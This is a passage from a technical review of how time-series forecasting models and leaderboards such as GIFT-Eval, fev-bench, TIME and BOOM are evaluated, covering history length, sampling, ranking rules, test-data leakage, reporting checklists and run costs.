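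Giving every model the same lookback would therefore favour some pretrained models over others, as it does among models trained on the benchmark. With 512 steps for every model, TimesFM-2.5 would lose about 12% relative to Chronos-Bolt (1.153 divided by 1.027). Xue and colleagues found that history length also affects how pretrained models compare with newly trained ones. On their benchmark of Alipay traffic, models trained on the data led with 96 past steps, while pretrained models led with 576 or more.

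In *Context Saturation in Zero-Shot Time-Series Foundation Models*, Nogales, Butera and colleagues looked for the shortest input with which a model reaches a given fraction of its best performance. For series with one dominant cycle, about two full cycles were enough, and they offer this as a rule for choosing the input length. By this rule, 512 steps are enough for hourly data with a weekly cycle, which need 336, but too few for five-minute data with a daily cycle, which need 576. The same model, limited to 512 steps, may therefore lose accuracy on one dataset but not on another.

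A longer history can make some pretrained models less accurate, so the longest available input is not a safe default for every model. *TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested four older pretrained models on ETTh1, giving them between 96 and 2,000 past steps to forecast the next 96. The first version of Moirai improved steadily with longer histories, while TimesFM, Timer and UniTS improved unevenly and sometimes became much worse. The test covers only one dataset and horizon, so it is weaker evidence about the average effect than the 70 configurations are.

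In their main results, Li and colleagues report the best score over several lookback windows. For the long-term datasets, these are 96, 336 and 512 steps. Their zero-shot test uses only the test period, so they apparently chose the window by its test error, which makes the reported errors too low.

### When a model gets less than the setting asks for

The history length set in a notebook is an upper limit, because a series may be too short to fill it. Xue and colleagues found that half of the series in GIFT-Eval have fewer than 200 time points. For those series, a history length of 512 gives the model the same input as one of 15,360.

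Even on configurations with long series, models often receive less history than their documented context length. Sikder and Pillutla calculated how much history the models received in 48 runs, covering four models on 12 configurations each. At the median test window, 13 runs fell short. On the us_births dataset, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 each received only 983 steps, although their documented lengths range from 2,048 to 15,360. A results table that listed the documented lengths would wrongly suggest that these three models received very different amounts of history.

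The most extreme case was Toto on the daily series of the M4 forecasting competition. It received 79 steps under both settings, although the median series in that configuration has at least 1,024. The notebook's rule for Toto may cut all series to the length of the shortest one. The two runs are identical, so comparing them cannot show any effect of the setting on these data.

The stated maximum length for Moirai-2.0's released weights is 512 steps, but the reference notebook passes 4,000. Sikder and Pillutla tested whether the extra steps affected the forecasts and found a median difference of 3.7% between the two settings, so neither the documentation of the weights nor the argument in the notebook reliably showed what length the model used.

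### One point forecast or the median of many samples

Toto outputs a probability distribution over future values. In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) chose a form of distribution that suits the long tails and extreme outliers common in monitoring data. To get a single forecast, the user can draw many possible futures and take the median at each step. If the user doesn't set a number of samples, the code returns a point forecast.

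Sikder and Pillutla tried both on the same 12 configurations. The values are geometric means of MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast:

| How Toto produced its forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Result on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard | 0.7699 |
| Median of 256 samples, as in the reference notebook | 0.7698 |
| One point forecast | 0.8126 |

The point forecast is 5.5% worse, and on individual configurations it differs from the leaderboard result by up to 28.6%. Repeating the 256-sample run with three seeds gave values between 0.7692 and 0.7709, so the gap is far larger than random variation. Sikder and Pillutla attribute it mainly, but not entirely, to the sampling, because the notebook's setting also changes some numerical options.

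The choice of summary matters because MASE measures absolute error, which the median of a distribution minimises. Suppose five equally likely outcomes are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Forecasting their median, 2, gives an average absolute error of 2.8, compared with 3.6 for their mean, 4, which is raised by the one large value.

The number of samples has a smaller effect. If the predicted distribution is normal and correct, taking the median of S samples instead of the exact median multiplies the expected absolute error by about

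$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{2S}}$$

This adds 0.8% for 100 samples, the default for distribution-based models in *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), and 0.3% for 256. The difference of about 0.5% is roughly the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of GIFT-Eval when their errors are averaged geometrically, so the sample count alone could change a model's rank.

### The smallest difference a leaderboard can detect

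The GIFT-Eval leaderboard ranks all entries by MASE on each of its 97 configurations and sorts them by their mean rank. This always produces a strict order. To judge how much of the order would survive on other data, Sikder and Pillutla treat the datasets as a sample of those that a pretrained model might meet. They define the resolution for a pair of entries as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% probability:

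$$\text{resolution} = \left(t_{0.975,\nu}+t_{0.80,\nu}\right)\times \text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error of the mean difference between the two entries, and ν is the degrees of freedom. The resolution of the whole leaderboard is the median over the nine pairs of adjacent entries in its top ten.

The 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, the number in the abstract of *GIFT-Eval*. If one model beats another on hourly solar data at a short horizon, it will probably do so at a longer horizon too. Sikder and Pillutla therefore calculate the standard error from differences between datasets instead of treating all configurations as independent. In the typical pair, the correlation within a dataset is 0.14. Eight configurations of one dataset then provide about as much evidence as four independent ones:

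$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.14}\approx 4$$

These are four of the nine neighbouring pairs on 7 September 2026, measured in rank places:

| Places | Gap in mean rank | Standard error | p-value | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 9.31 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 0.69 | 6.67 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.07 | 2.29 | 0.98 | 6.80 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.036 | 1.74 |

For places 4 and 5, ν is 17.1, so the two t-values are 2.11 and 0.86. Multiplying their sum by 2.24 gives a resolution of about 6.7 rank places. The median resolution over all nine pairs is 6.8 places, but the median gap between neighbours is 0.91. The top ten spans 11.0 places, less than twice the median resolution.

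The reliability of a gap depends on its consistency across datasets as well as its size. The leader is 4.25 places ahead of the second entry, but the difference is not statistically significant because the lead varies greatly from dataset to dataset. The ninth entry's lead over the tenth is much smaller but more consistent, and this is the only neighbouring pair with a p-value below 0.05. Correcting for the nine pairs tested raises that p-value to 0.33.

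More data would help only slowly, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. For places 4 and 5, and with the large-sample multiplier of 2.80, detecting the observed gap would take

$$28\times\left(\frac{2.80\times 2.24}{0.91}\right)^2\approx 1{,}330$$

datasets. Sikder and Pillutla obtain 1,342 from unrounded values, 48 times the present number. They consider this a lower estimate, because the differences between models vary more on datasets from other sources.

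The calculation is relevant to anyone who plans to use a model on new data, which is the purpose of a zero-shot model, even though the 28 datasets are not a random sample from a defined population and the repetition it describes is imaginary. Someone who cares only about these 28 datasets can read the ranks as exact, apart from differences in how people ran the models. A standard error cannot account for those differences. For example, if a user passes a model too little history on every dataset, all of its scores are wrong, and the variation between datasets doesn't reveal the error.

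### Why BOOM separates its entries and the others do not

Sikder and Pillutla repeated the calculation on other leaderboards. Two of them, *fev-bench* and TIME, resemble GIFT-Eval. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks assembled from public data, many with additional inputs such as prices or weather. It ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. TIME (Qiao and colleagues) has 98 tasks on newly collected data. BOOM, which Cohen and colleagues released with Toto, consists of measurements from Datadog's own computer systems.

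| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution | Median gap in the top ten | Resolution divided by gap | Neighbouring pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 6.80 places | 0.91 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 families of datasets | 7.51 points | 2.08 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 2.4% | 0.21% | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM | 2,554 series | 0.196 places | 0.312 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
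| BOOM | 36 groups by domain and type | 0.420 places | 0.312 | 1.35 | 6 of 9 |
| BOOM | 23 domains | 0.635 places | 0.312 | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

Counting the data sources in a benchmark requires judgement. Qiao and colleagues count 50 datasets in TIME because they treat the same measurements at two sampling rates as two datasets. Sikder and Pillutla count 39 in TIME, and they group the 96 datasets in fev-bench into 39 families.

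BOOM can separate all ten leading entries if each of its 2,554 series counts as an independent source. Grouping the series by domain, which gives 23 groups, makes the resolution more than three times coarser. Part of this comes from the larger t-values that a test with few groups requires, particularly as one domain contains 44% of the data. But even with only four degrees of freedom, the multiplier would rise by just a third, from 2.8 to 3.7, so most of the change comes from a larger standard error. Grouping would leave the standard error almost unchanged if the series in a domain were independent, so the increase suggests that the same models tend to do better on series in the same domain.

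The right grouping depends on where the result will be used. Each series is a reasonable unit for choosing a model for more series from the same kinds of systems at Datadog, while the domain is a better unit for a new kind of system. BOOM's scores can't show how much the ranking would change at another company, because all its data come from Datadog. Where the result will be used also matters for Toto's lead on BOOM. Cohen and colleagues report that Toto's error on a probabilistic measure is 12% lower than that of the next best method. They kept the test data, from staging systems, separate from the production data used to train Toto, but both come from Datadog's monitoring, which the other models had not been trained on.

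The smaller leaderboards can still detect large differences. Shchur and colleagues (2025) reported that Chronos-2 won 91% of its comparisons on fev-bench, while TiRex, which came second, won 83%. When they resampled the 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times, Chronos-2 had a significant lead over every other model they compared it with, but there was no clear winner between TiRex and third-placed TimesFM-2.5. This procedure treats all tasks as independent, so its confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow where several tasks come from related data.

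Public leaderboards become harder to interpret as good entries accumulate. Between 7 September and 13 November 2026, GIFT-Eval grew from 128 to 170 displayed entries. The median gap between neighbours in its top ten fell from 0.91 to 0.48 rank places, while the resolution worsened from 6.8 to 17.3. When more entries are of similar quality, the same small change in error moves a model past more competitors.

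### How a new entry can reverse two others

A mean rank depends on every other model in the table, so a newcomer can change the order of two entries that nobody has rerun. Suppose model A beats model B on three datasets out of five. Then model C arrives, which is worse than both on those three but falls between them on the other two:

| Datasets | Ranks before C arrives | Ranks after C arrives |
|---|---|---|
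| 1 to 3 | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 2, C 3 |
| 4 and 5 | B 1, A 2 | B 1, C 2, A 3 |
| Mean rank | A 1.4, B 1.6 | B 1.6, A 1.8, C 2.6 |

C comes last, but it moves B ahead of A. No forecast by A or B has changed.

To find out how often this happens, Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four leaderboards. At each update, they looked at entries that were already in the top ten and whose files had not changed, and counted the pairs that swapped places:

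| Leaderboard and rule | Reversed pairs | Updates with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, mean rank | 20 | 14 of 141 |
| TIME, mean rank | 13 | 12 of 44 |
| Chronos Benchmark II, mean rank | 8 | 3 of 11 |
| fev-bench, win rate | 2 | 2 of 30 |

That makes 43 pairs in 31 of 226 updates, or about one update in seven. TIME sorts its main table by a different rule, so its 13 reversals are in an additional column of ranks.

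On 7 September 2026, three new entries on GIFT-Eval reversed the order of three existing ones. The mean ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent changed from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, respectively. Such small changes affected the order only because the gaps between the models were even smaller. The data could not support ranking these models so finely, either before or after the new entries.

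The rule also allows manipulation. When Sikder and Pillutla added a near-copy of one displayed entry, with every error multiplied by 1.000001, the top ten changed order in 42 of 128 trials. A developer could influence how competitors rank just by submitting several similar models.

Win rates have the same property. A model with rank r among M models beats M − r of the other M − 1, so its average win rate W follows directly from its mean rank R:

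$$W=\frac{M-R}{M-1}$$

Shchur and colleagues point out this equivalence and warn that win rates change as new models are added. On fev-bench in October 2026, ChakraTS had a higher win rate than TimesFM-3, 85.39% to 85.26%. After an unrelated model was added, TimesFM-3 led by 84.91% to 84.66%.

### The geometric mean and its weak point

The alternative is to average the errors instead of the ranks. For each task r, the leaderboard divides the model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios over all R tasks:

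$$G=\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_{r,\text{model}}}{E_{r,\text{naive}}}\right)$$

This score depends only on the model and a fixed baseline, so a new entry cannot reverse the order of two existing ones. TIME ranks its entries by this score. The skill score on fev-bench is 1 − G, except that it limits extreme ratios. In the replayed histories of the four leaderboards, the geometric mean produced no reversals.

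A few datasets can dominate a geometric mean because the logarithm of an error ratio has no bound, whereas a rank can move by only as many places as there are entries. On GIFT-Eval, neighbouring models typically differ by 0.0045 in the logarithm of their geometric mean. A model can overtake a neighbour that far ahead by reducing its error by 5.3% on the eight configurations of a single dataset, even if its error on the other 89 stays the same.

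The concentration also makes significance tests unreliable. Sikder and Pillutla calculated how much each dataset contributes to the estimated variance of the difference between two models, for all 45 pairs in the top ten of GIFT-Eval. Under the geometric mean, one dataset supplied more than half of the variance in 28 pairs, most often the solar power dataset. Under mean rank, this happened in three pairs. In simulations with no true difference, the same test at the 5% level raised false alarms in 5.2% of cases for mean ranks and 15.7% for the geometric mean.

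They found a better test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which had a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. It averages the difference between two models within each dataset, so that every dataset counts once, and then ranks the 28 averages by size. It tests whether one model does better on a typical dataset, which is slightly different from whether it has the lower geometric mean over all 97 configurations. Under this test too, no difference between neighbouring models in the top ten remains significant after correction.

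The choice of ranking rule can affect which model to recommend. All ten leading entries on GIFT-Eval in September 2026 were agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasting models for each series, and nine of them declared no code for reproducing their results. Only two entries could not be distinguished from the leader by mean rank, but 15 could not by geometric mean and the signed-rank test, including TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model with public weights. A user who needs a system they can rebuild could reasonably choose TimesFM-3, even though the leaderboard lists it below the ten pipelines.

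Rankings can depend on the unit of averaging even when the averaging rule stays the same. Qiao and colleagues calculated geometric means over tasks and over single variables, and the rankings differed because a dataset with many variables counts for more in the average over variables. They regard the right level of averaging as an open question.

### Test data in the pretraining collection

A zero-shot score is meaningful only if the model has not already learned the test series. Many pretraining collections draw on the same public sources as the benchmarks. Xue and colleagues describe two ways information can leak. The model may have trained on the test series themselves, or on other series affected by the same events, such as electricity demand in a neighbouring region during the same heat wave.

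Searching for copies finds only some of the overlap, because a series can reappear under another name or on another scale. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Elecdemand, which contains part of a collection on Australian electricity demand with every value divided by 1,000. A low error doesn't prove leakage, because some series are easy to forecast.

They therefore tested a different sign of leakage. They trained each model briefly on the dataset and measured how fast its error fell and how much its weights changed. A model already trained on the data should improve quickly with little change to its weights. Because models may also learn easy datasets quickly, they compared the result with four reference models that had no pretraining on time series. They used developers' lists of training data to label datasets as seen or unseen, covering six models and 137 datasets.

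The method worked better than the alternatives but is still weak. Its best version reached a Matthews correlation of 0.125, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a balanced accuracy of 60%, where chance is 50%. It labeled 292 of 300 model-dataset combinations clean on TIME, whose developers collected its datasets after the six models were released. That adds little evidence that TIME is free of leakage, because the method rarely flags any dataset as contaminated. If it correctly labels about 97% of clean datasets, a balanced accuracy of 60% means that it detects only about a quarter of contaminated ones.

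Leaderboards therefore rely on what developers declare. On GIFT-Eval, developers declare test-data leakage for 17 entries. On fev-bench, developers must report every task whose data they used in training, and Shchur and colleagues replace the model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt. *$t_0$* (2026) declares eight such tasks for the model t0-alpha, which lowers its skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%. Its relative error rises by about 1.2%, more than the typical gap of 0.8% between neighbours in the top ten, so disclosure can lower a model's rank. The rule doesn't cover training on the same data at another sampling rate.

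One way to address the problem is to collect new data. TIME's 50 datasets come from government portals, companies, research repositories and competitions, and earlier forecasting benchmarks had rarely or never used them. This allows fairer comparisons among models that existed before TIME. *TS-ICL* (2026), for example, uses it to compare another pretrained model with models left out of an earlier test. But this protection weakens over time because, as Shchur and colleagues note, nothing stops future developers from training on TIME. It will then also depend on developers honestly declaring their training data. Developers can also adapt to a public test without training on it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated use of a fixed test set encourages developers to tune their models to it, so that scores partly measure familiarity with the test.

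The other way to keep test values out of a model's training data is to collect forecasts before those values exist. TS-Arena, a platform by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, registers each forecast in advance and scores it once the real values arrive. Shchur and colleagues object that developers may wait months for results, which makes this approach unsuitable for everyday model development. Sikder and Pillutla could not reproduce TS-Arena's ranking because the update formula for its ratings is not public.

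## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

A published forecast error means little without the settings that produced it. Researchers have proposed several lists of settings to report, some for models trained on the benchmark and some for pretrained models.

### The proposed conventions side by side

Ait Yahia and colleagues end their code audit with a six-item checklist for trained models. Sikder and Pillutla propose five fields that a leaderboard should record for each pretrained model, because two honest evaluations of the same model can differ in them. Sun and colleagues call for repeated runs, significance tests and a fairer way to choose the lookback window. Arranged by subject, their recommendations are:

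| Subject | Ait Yahia and colleagues | Sikder and Pillutla | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Results at a common L, such as 720, and at each model's best L among 96, 336 and 720 | Steps received per series: median and minimum over the test windows | Each model's best L, chosen on validation data |
| Test windows | Drop-last off, and a statement saying so | Number of windows and their stride | – |
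| Repetition | – | Number of sample paths, and the summary scored | Several runs (they use ten), with significance tests |
| Normalisation | – | Whether the inputs were scaled, and by which statistic | – |
| Aggregation | – | The rule that turns separate scores into the displayed number | – |
| Size and cost | Parameters counted from the released code; operations, peak memory and processor time | – | – |
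| Simple reference | Seasonal naive forecast | – | A simple feedforward network |
| Extra inputs | Whether the model uses its position in the cycle | – | – |

Ait Yahia and colleagues ask for operation counts because a model's size is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. In one comparison on Electricity, TimeMixer and iTransformer had similar parameter counts (5.58 and 5.47 million), but TimeMixer needed 30.3 billion multiply-accumulate operations and iTransformer needed 1.79 billion.

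History length (L) is the only subject on which all three groups make a recommendation, and they disagree about how to set it. Ait Yahia and colleagues want one table with a common L, Sun and colleagues consider a fixed L misleading, and Abdelmalak and colleagues recommend always tuning it. A paper can follow all three by printing one table with a common L and another with the best L, but the best L depends on the search range. Abdelmalak and colleagues stop at 720 steps, while Sun and colleagues go up to 1,344. It also depends on whether validation or test error is used to choose it, which the six-item checklist doesn't specify. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, that choice changed DUET's error on ETTh1 at H = 720 by 16%.

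Sun and colleagues leave Weather and Exchange out of their main count of wins because a separate linear model for each variable had the lowest error on both. Ait Yahia and colleagues instead keep Exchange as a negative control, a dataset on which models that rely on a cycle should have no advantage.

None of the three lists includes the dates of the split or the rule for windows that cross a boundary. Two papers could follow every recommendation and still report results for test periods of ETTh1 that overlap by only 19 days. The lists also omit the size of the hyperparameter search, the number of failed runs, the source of copied scores and the definition of any limit on training data. One sentence is often enough to define such a limit, for example: "We trained on the first 864 hours of the training period, computed the scaling from the same hours, and used the full validation period for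 early stopping."

### What leaderboards record today

Leaderboards for pretrained models do not yet require the five fields. Sikder and Pillutla found that none of the forecasting leaderboards records how much history a model received, and that nobody can recover any of the five fields from their published files. The evaluation software sets three of the five, so a leaderboard could collect those automatically.

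GIFT-Eval records whether an entry has code for reproducing its results, but accepts entries without it. In September 2026, no such code was declared for 42% of its 130 registered entries and for nine of the top ten.

Some benchmarks do not publish enough for outsiders to check their rankings. Sikder and Pillutla could analyse six leaderboards because these publish each entry's score on every task or series. They found no files with such scores for TFB, the Time-Series-Library (TSLib), the Monash archive, ProbTS or the first Chronos benchmark.

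For trained models, the results table in a paper serves as the leaderboard. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto observe that tables of MSE and MAE at fixed horizons still dominate at major conferences, including KDD, AAAI and NeurIPS. These tables omit the split, the test loader and the selection rule, so readers have to look for them in the text and the code.

### A complete statement for one comparison

Experiments by Abdelmalak and colleagues provide most of the entries in a full statement comparing DLinear with the channel-independent PatchTST on ETTh1 at H = 720. Entries marked with an asterisk follow the usual benchmark code, and anyone reusing the statement should confirm them in the repository.

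| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | ETTh1, 7 variables, first 14,400 of 17,420 hours |
| Split | 8,640 hours for training, 2,880 for validation, 2,880 for testing |
| Boundary rule* | Inputs may start before a period, but all targets lie inside it |
| Scaling* | Mean and standard deviation of each variable over the training hours |
| Limit on training data* | None: 7,409 training windows for DLinear, 7,585 for PatchTST |
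| Test windows | All 2,161*, with drop-last off |
| Search | 20 trials per model, with L from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 |
| Selection rule | Lowest validation MSE |
| Chosen settings, DLinear | L = 512, learning rate 0.0078 |
| Chosen settings, PatchTST | L = 336, learning rate 0.00000178, two layers of width 512, patches of 16 steps at a stride of 4, dropout 0.438 |
| Training | Adam optimiser, batch size 32, at most 100 epochs, stopping after 10 without improvement |
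| Seeds | 3001 to 3005 for both models |
| Software and hardware | Python 3.12.1, PyTorch 2.4, Optuna 3.6.1; NVIDIA RTX 3090 and 4090 |
| Extra inputs | None |
| Parameters | DLinear 738,720; PatchTST about 33.4 million |
| Origin of the scores | New runs of both models by the same team |
| Mean test MSE | DLinear 0.481; PatchTST 0.437 |
| Reference | Seasonal naive forecast with a 24-hour cycle: 0.655 |

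The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes. DLinear consists of two linear maps, with 2 × (512 × 720 + 720) = 738,720 parameters in total. Most of PatchTST's parameters are in its output layer, which connects 82 patches of 512 values each to 720 future steps and so has 82 × 512 × 720 ≈ 30.2 million weights.

The statement still lacks the spread between seeds at this horizon. Abdelmalak and colleagues publish standard deviations averaged over the four horizons, but the column labels appear to be wrong. The column labeled as the channel-independent Crossformer has a value for Traffic, even though that model ran out of memory on that dataset. DLinear did run on Traffic, but its column has no value there. The Crossformer column therefore probably belongs to DLinear, which would make DLinear's standard deviation on ETTh1 0.0002 instead of the listed 0.0222.

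PatchTST's listed standard deviation of 0.0030 is also doubtful, because PatchTST and TSMixer have identical standard deviations on nine of the eleven datasets that list one for both. Even so, the difference of 0.044 is unlikely to be seed noise. With five runs, PatchTST's standard deviation would have to exceed about 0.035 for the difference not to be significant at the 5% level.

With these settings, PatchTST has 9% lower error than DLinear at H = 720. The result does not extend to the other horizons, where DLinear is ahead:

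| Test MSE on ETTh1 | H = 96 | H = 192 | H = 336 | H = 720 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.435 | 0.481 | 0.4235 |
| PatchTST | 0.375 | 0.419 | 0.459 | 0.437 | 0.4225 |

PatchTST's error is lower at H = 720 than at H = 336, although distant steps are usually harder to forecast. The search for H = 336 resulted in L = 96 and probably missed a better setting. The first 336 steps of the 720-step forecasts might well have a lower error than the forecasts made for H = 336.

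DLinear's error is 27% lower than that of the reference forecast, the seasonal naive, and PatchTST's is 33% lower. But Ait Yahia and colleagues also fitted linear maps to the same task by least squares, with L = 720. An unrestricted map scored 0.434, and one that applies the same set of only 900 weights at every hour of the day scored 0.426. Both errors are slightly lower than the tuned PatchTST's.

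DLinear could represent either map if it received 720 inputs, so its higher error probably comes from its training or its window length. The comparison does not show that this task needs attention layers.

### What the runs cost

Suppose a researcher compares two models on seven datasets at four horizons. That makes 56 combinations. Training each one at five lookback lengths with five seeds takes

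$$56 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}400$$

runs. A cheaper plan is to try each length with one seed, choose the length with the lowest validation error, and then train only that setting with five new seeds:

$$56 \times 5 + 56 \times 5 = 560$$

This saves 60% of the runs, but one unlucky run can lead to the wrong length. Suppose the true validation errors of two lengths differ by d, and the error of a single run varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of choosing the worse length with n seeds per length is

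$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| s | d | Wrong choice with one seed | Wrong choice with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.003 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 34% | 17% |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 8% | 0.1% |

A wrong choice raises the error by only d, so the average increase in the second row is about 0.001, which is still as large as many published leads. It mainly affects models whose results vary a lot between seeds, so the plan that uses less compute slightly favours stable models such as DLinear. The five final runs all use the same L, so their spread does not include the uncertainty about which L to choose.

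A compromise is to train with two more seeds at each of the two best lookback lengths, choose the length with the lower average validation error over three runs, and then add two runs at that length. This takes 280 + 224 + 112 = 616 runs, only 56 more than the plan with fewer runs.

A second table at a common L adds at most 280 runs to the 560-run plan, bringing the total to at most 840. The other hyperparameters also need tuning. With the design of Abdelmalak and colleagues, 20 trials for each of the 56 combinations take 1,120 runs and five final seeds for each take 280, which again makes 1,400. The same number of runs can therefore cover either a full grid of lengths and seeds with all other settings fixed, or a broader search that tries each setting once.

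Running ten seeds at every lookback length takes considerably more compute. Sun and colleagues compared three models on seven datasets, with four or five candidate lengths per dataset. Using ten seeds for each length would require 3,600 runs.

### Checking a published comparison

A reader can check most of a paper's settings without training a model. The checks below start with the settings that can make two scores impossible to compare. The run scripts matter as much as the paper's text because they often override the defaults in the code.

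1. Find the split. For ETT, check whether "6:2:2" refers to the whole file or to its first 20 months. If the log prints the number of test windows, compare it with the expected number, which is 2,161 for ETTh1 at H = 720 under the usual rule.
2. Find L for each model, including every baseline. The scripts usually call it `seq_len`.
3. Find the test loader and look for `drop_last`. Check the date too, because developers may have corrected the code after publishing their tables.
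4. Count the seeds, and find out what any ± sign means. The CycleNet and TQNet repositories contain the results for each seed, so a reader can recalculate their averages.
5. Trace the baseline numbers. If a baseline's scores match an earlier paper to the last digit at every horizon, the researchers probably copied them, so repeat the first four steps for that paper.
6. Find the selection rule. Some training scripts print the test error after every epoch, which does no harm if only the validation error decides which weights and settings to keep.

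The answers determine which scores a reader can compare:

| Finding | Valid comparison |
|---|---|
| Same split, scaling, horizon and test windows, with all settings chosen on validation data | Scores from different papers |
| The same, but with a different L for each model | Tuned forecasting systems, but not designs given equal history |
| Different test periods or scaling, or missing test windows | Only models that went through the same code |
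| L chosen on test error | Only scores chosen in the same way from similar sets of lengths |
| Baselines copied from a paper with other settings | None until someone reruns the baselines |

If a paper doesn't report the spread across seeds, the reader can take a rough value from another study of the same model and dataset, and treat gaps smaller than that value as undecided.

Claims about model size need the same kind of check. In their audit, Ait Yahia and colleagues built each model with its own released code and counted the trainable parameters. The highest published parameter count for FITS on Electricity is 289 times the lowest. The two counts are for different forecast horizons, but in the default code the difference in horizon accounts for a factor of only 1.8.

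Ait Yahia and colleagues name three other possible causes: the cutoff frequency, separate weights for each variable, and how complex numbers are counted. FITS uses complex weights, each with a real and an imaginary part, and PyTorch's standard count treats each one as a single parameter. This explains the whole difference in one case, where a paper lists 840 parameters at L = H = 96, exactly half of the 1,680 in the audit.

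SparseTSF has 145 parameters in its released code at L = 720 and H = 96. The PhaseFormer paper lists 4,509 for it on Electricity, 31 times as many, and 17,949 on Traffic, 124 times as many. Some conclusions hold despite such differences. Even with the largest candidate figures at H = 96, PatchTST and iTransformer have at least 75 times as many parameters as SparseTSF, TimeBase and FITS.

More precise claims about accuracy and size often cannot be confirmed. Ait Yahia and colleagues tried to match each model's error with the size of the network that produced it, but could confirm only one pair. This was TimeBase on Electricity, which reached an average MSE of 0.167 with 214 parameters at H = 96. PatchTST scored 0.169 with about 1.4 million parameters.

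PhaseFormer is the hardest case because its released script builds much larger networks for Traffic than its paper lists. The paper reports that PhaseFormer has the lowest error of six models on that dataset. An appendix describes a network with two layers and four routers, the units through which the model exchanges information between times of day. The script builds a two-layer network only at horizon H = 96, and a wider one-layer network at longer horizons. The size of the network that produced the published Traffic errors is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 240.

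The PhaseFormer paper also tests two network sizes on Traffic at H = 96. A version with 37,000 parameters had an MSE of 0.360, and one with 1,700 had 0.361. Size hardly mattered at that horizon, but the script uses its largest network at the longer ones. A reader can still compare PhaseFormer's Traffic errors with the other models' errors in the same table, but they are not evidence of what a network with about 1,000 parameters can do. Ait Yahia and colleagues call this a reproducibility gap and do not claim that the published results are wrong.

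### Whether repeatable settings measure anything useful

A fully reported benchmark may still not measure what forecasters need. In March 2026, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argued that the standard protocol established a "reproducible but narrowly defined notion of forecasting success". They wrote that users may care more about the direction of a trend, the timing of a season or the quality of a decision than about the average error. For example, investors use moving averages to follow price trends, although these do not minimise forecast error.

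Unequal costs give a simple example of the problem. Suppose tomorrow's electricity demand will be either 100 or 120 units, with equal probability, and each missing unit costs four times as much as each surplus unit:

| Forecast | MSE | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 120 | 200 | 10 |

A forecast of 110 has the lowest possible MSE, but planning for 120 costs less than half as much as planning for 110. A benchmark based on MSE would rank the more expensive forecast higher, even if the researchers reported their seeds and splits carefully.

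Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose evaluating forecasts by how close they are to the observed values, how well they preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and how useful they are for decisions. They also recommend examining errors window by window. They plot DLinear's best, typical and worst forecasts of oil temperature on ETTm2 to show how much an average can hide. A large error in one window may come from an anomaly that no model could have predicted, and a model designed to smooth over isolated outliers may score worse while following the underlying pattern better.

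The main reply to this objection is that any better target also needs a repeatable measurement. To find out whether one model leads to cheaper electricity purchases than another, a researcher still has to test both on the same days, choose the models' settings without looking at those days, and check whether the difference exceeds the variation between seeds. Measures of trend or seasonality need the same controls. Window-level analysis also requires researchers to define an anomaly in advance and apply the definition to every model, because otherwise they could excuse a model's worst windows as anomalies after seeing the results.

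This reply supports careful reporting, but it does not justify ranking models by MSE alone. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want to keep benchmarks and add information to the averages. Their claim that the current rankings misdirect research is harder to assess, because they support it with arguments and examples but do not measure how often a lower MSE goes with a worse decision.

If researchers published their forecasts along with their scores, anyone could apply a new cost function or a test of seasonality without retraining the models. For ETTh1 at H = 720, one run produces 10.9 million values (2,161 windows × 7 variables × 720 steps), or about 44 megabytes in 32-bit format. One run on Traffic would take about 6.9 gigabytes. Saving only every 23rd window would reduce that to about 0.3 gigabytes. The saved set would still include forecasts starting at every hour of the day, because 23 and 24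 have no common factor.
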